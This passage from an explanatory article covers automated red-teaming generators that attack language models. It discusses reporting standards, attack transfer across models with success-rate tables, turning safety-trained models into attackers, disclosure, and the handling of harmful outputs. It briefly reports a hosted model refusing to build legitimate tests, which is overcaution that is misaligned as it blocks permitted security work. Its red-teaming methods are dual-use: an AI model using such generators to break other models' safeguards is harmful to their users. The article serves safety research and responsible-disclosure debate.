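- **Budget.** How many messages the generator wrote, how many the shop sent, how many tries each message got, and how many queries went into training the generator beforehand. The last figure is easy to leave out, and a generator that has already made 100,000 queries will look very efficient in its next 200.
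- **Judge.** Who or what labelled the replies, by what written standard, and with what precision and recall on a random sample that people also labelled. If the same judge rewarded the generator, the report should say so.
- **Selection rule.** How the loop chose messages at each stage, including any filter, and whether the choice was random with known probabilities. The success rate on the selected messages should appear next to the rate on a random sample of the candidates.
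- **Stopping rule.** Whether the shop fixed the number of rounds in advance or stopped because of what it saw, and how many runs it started. Runs that found nothing belong in the report.
- **Held-out tests.** How the target does against attacks that played no part in training it or in choosing the method, and how the shop kept them separate.

Zhang and colleagues say that a study meant to confirm their results would need to register its budgets in advance, use the same random seeds in the conditions it compares, report a baseline for every model, give confidence intervals, and use calibrated or combined judges. Their paper doesn't do all of this, and they call the gaps it reports descriptive.

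The shop should also save each message's selection probability while the loop runs, which takes one extra column in a log file. Without these probabilities, nobody can reweight the results later, because the surrogate that produced the probabilities will have changed by the next round.

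## What are the risks of building and sharing an attack generator?

After a few rounds, the shop has a list of messages that made its bot leak and the generator that wrote them, both of which are worth stealing. If the list gets out, the shop can train the bot to refuse those messages, then run the list again to check the fix. The shop has no equivalent fix for a stolen generator, because whoever has it can use it to write new messages.

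Suppose the shop trains its bot on the leaked list, and this cuts the generator's success rate from 7% to 1%. Every message on the list now fails, but 1,000 new messages from the generator would still produce about ten leaks. A thief who can query the bot could also keep training the generator. In SEAS, one extra round of training against the old target made the generator much more successful against the updated target.

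### Do the attacks work on other models?

A generator would be less dangerous if its attacks worked only on the model it trained against. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to other models. They trained three APRT generators, each against a different open model, then tried all three on every open model and on two closed ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The table shows the percentage of attacks that drew a reply the researchers' reward models scored as both unsafe and helpful.

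| Model attacked | Generator trained on Vicuna | Generator trained on Llama-2 | Generator trained on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 74.6 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama-2 | 40.2 | 49.2 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3 | 46.5 | 49 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 39 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

Human evaluators put the Llama-3 generator's success rate at 50% on GPT-4o and 39% on Claude 3.5. An attacker could therefore practise unmonitored on a free model before trying a commercial one. Not all attacks transfer, though, and gradient-based ones almost never worked on either commercial model.

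The GPT-4o figure calls for some caution because the generator's starting examples had all worked on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company. Claude 3.5 is the cleaner test. The paper also describes the transfer test in two ways, either as the trained generators attacking the new models directly or as reusing attacks that had already worked on Llama-3. If the second description is right, 50% is the share of those attacks that transferred, and the success rate over all requests would be closer to 27%, since people judged 54% of the attacks on Llama-3 successful.

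Those models are now old, and the evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks against several GPT versions, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Attacks also transferred unevenly in their experiment with nine fixed models. GPT-5.6 resisted most of GPT-Red's attacks, but it had trained on attacks from the same generator, so its resistance is weak evidence about models that hadn't. All the language models they name as targets are OpenAI's, so their results don't show how well GPT-Red would work against another company's.

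### Can a safety-trained model become an attacker?

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which an NVIDIA team published in April 2026, is evidence that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still make a good attack generator. The team deliberately started from Qwen3-8B, which has safety training, instead of an "uncensored" model.

| Attack success rate | Before training | After training |
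|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| Goals never seen in training | 20.9% | 29.4% |

A second version of the generator, which had looked weaker during development, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. So the training carried over to new goals, though the gain was much smaller than on familiar ones. Part of the drop from 85% to 29.4% may come from different grading methods, since a language model graded the familiar goals and fixed detection programs graded the unseen ones.

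Before any attack training, the safety-trained model already wrote attacks that worked a fifth to a third of the time (middle column). Its safety training evidently hadn't taught it to refuse to write attacks, at least when the instructions were detailed.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* shows that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on safety training to stop people from turning the model into an attack generator. It doesn't show that a small trained generator can beat a frontier model, because the target models had only 8 and 12 billion parameters and no people checked the results.

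Refusals are a bigger nuisance for people who use a hosted model, because they can't retrain it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, then picks and runs the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the model running the agent sometimes refused to build a legitimate test. The team got around this by using Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

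### What have the developers released?

OpenAI explains in its post that it keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from its deployed models to keep the attack skills it trained into GPT-Red away from malicious users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, goes further, writing that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to let anyone else near. The GPT-Red paper does, however, print a number of sample attacks, alongside replies in which older models obey and GPT-5.6 doesn't.

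Jiang and colleagues published APRT's code and seed data, and Yun and colleagues published the code for Active Attacks. Dreadnode's agent runs on an open-source toolkit with more than 45 kinds of attack.

Publishing the code but withholding the trained generator hinders misuse more when training is expensive. An Active Attacks run takes about a day on one graphics card, so publishing its code is close to publishing the generator. Few organisations could afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale, so withholding that trained model is an obstacle to misuse.

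### The case for openness

The simplest argument for sharing an attack generator is that it lets other researchers replicate the results. They can run APRT's released code and consult it for details missing from the paper, but nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-Red's results.

Sharing can also help developers who lack the resources to run their own attack loop. The prompts that Yun and colleagues found by attacking one small model helped nine other models resist nearly all the test attacks, though those attacks came from generators trained against the same small model. They shared a list of prompts between models, not the generator, so the result supports giving other developers the prompts, which carry less risk.

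Dheekonda argues instead that the techniques in his toolkit are already public and that defenders need to test their systems before attackers do. He also concedes to Help Net Security that his agent lowers the skill needed to run attacks. In the test he and his co-authors describe, one operator ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, or one every 16 seconds, and an attacker would be able to work at the same speed.

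### The case for restriction

The main worry is misuse, which the APRT and NVIDIA papers both acknowledge in their ethics statements. The NVIDIA team judges that awareness and access do more good than harm. Neither paper tries to measure the harm, and none of the work above documents a criminal using a released generator. The evidence for misuse is therefore indirect, resting on the facts that generators work, some of their attacks transfer, and small generators take little compute to train.

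There is better evidence that fixes reach models unevenly. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded much more often on older GPT-5 models, so a business that hasn't upgraded remains more exposed. The problem is worse for open models. A company can replace a model it hosts for everyone at once, but it can't update copies that people have downloaded. An attack on an open model stays useful as long as anyone runs an old copy.

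Withholding an attack does not always keep it secret for long. A separate team found one of GPT-Red's attacks at about the same time as GPT-Red did.

On this evidence, publishing the code for a small research generator seems defensible, because it lets others check the work and adds little to what a capable attacker could already build. The case for publishing GPT-Red looks weak. OpenAI could meet most of the need for replication by letting outside testers run the model under supervision, without giving them a copy.

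### Telling the developer first

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. This doesn't always happen with language models.

In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues reported that their agent had succeeded in about 85% of its attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. Their appendix carries a content warning and prints selected harmful outputs, including malicious code and dangerous chemical instructions. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he hadn't coordinated with Meta before publication and that the work was meant mainly for "awareness and research demonstration". He also hadn't checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

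The 85% figure is weak evidence about current systems, because Llama Scout came out in April 2025 and the same model, Kimi 2.5, both ran the attacks and judged them. Telling Meta first might not have protected many users, since Meta couldn't have recalled the downloaded copies, but it would have given the company a chance to warn people and test newer versions.

Printing the outputs is harder to defend than printing the attacks, because a fix to the model can make an attack useless, but dangerous instructions still work. The paper could have made its point by giving the type of harm, a severity score and a redacted excerpt, and the team could have sent the full text to Meta.

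OpenAI did better with the vending-machine agent that GPT-Red broke into. It disclosed the flaws, though new safeguards were still being tested when it published. Disclosure was also easy in that case because the attack concerned a single known system, whereas a transferable attack affects several companies at once. APRT's attacks worked on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the paper prints example attacks and replies but doesn't mention notifying the three developers.

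A finder who has a generator should also use it to test the developer's fix, because the developer might block only the prompts that were reported. Suppose the shop's supplier says that it has fixed the bot. The finder could have the generator write 200 new messages and send them all to the bot. If none works, the generator's success rate is probably below 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a few work, that would show that the supplier had patched the examples but not the weakness.

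Automated reports can make this follow-up look finished when it isn't. Dreadnode's agent labels each finding by type of problem under public frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Somebody still has to decide whether the finding is real, who needs to hear about it and when to publish. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance tags is easy to mistake for security.

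### Storing harmful replies

An attack loop also builds up an archive of dangerous answers. SEAS produced 125,000 replies in a single round. Dreadnode's system records every exchange, grades the findings by severity and can export the evidence. These records would be as useful to a thief as they are to a tester, because the thief could find the worst answers without running any attacks.

The safest policy is to delete the text of harmful replies soon after labelling and keep only the label, the score and the selection probability. But then nobody can correct the labels if the judge was wrong. In the expired-code example, the shop could discover the mistake only by rereading the replies. A reasonable compromise is to keep a random sample of the full text in restricted storage, with a deletion date, and delete the rest earlier. The most dangerous categories may need stricter rules, and in many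 countries it is illegal even to possess some sexual material involving children.

### Protecting the people who read them

Jiang's team sorted 8,881 malicious prompts by hand into 14 categories, including violence and harm to children, and people also graded the target's replies. The paper opens with a warning that its content may be upsetting, but it describes no protection for the people who did the sorting and grading.

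Efficient checking exposes reviewers to more harmful replies. If a target fails on 7% of prompts, a person who reads 40 random replies will see about three harmful ones. Suppose the 40 instead consist of 20 replies judged harmful, 10 uncertain cases and 10 replies judged safe. If 90% of those judged harmful and half of the uncertain cases are in fact harmful, the person will see about 23, nearly eight times as many.

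An automated judge can do most of the reading, but people still have to check it, and they learn most about its false alarms by reading the replies it marked as successes. A team can reduce the harm to these readers by letting them refuse whole categories, limiting how long they spend on the worst material, and hiding each reply until they choose to open it. It can also stop once it has enough labels. For example, if the judge's true precision is 90%, about 35 judged successes are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points.
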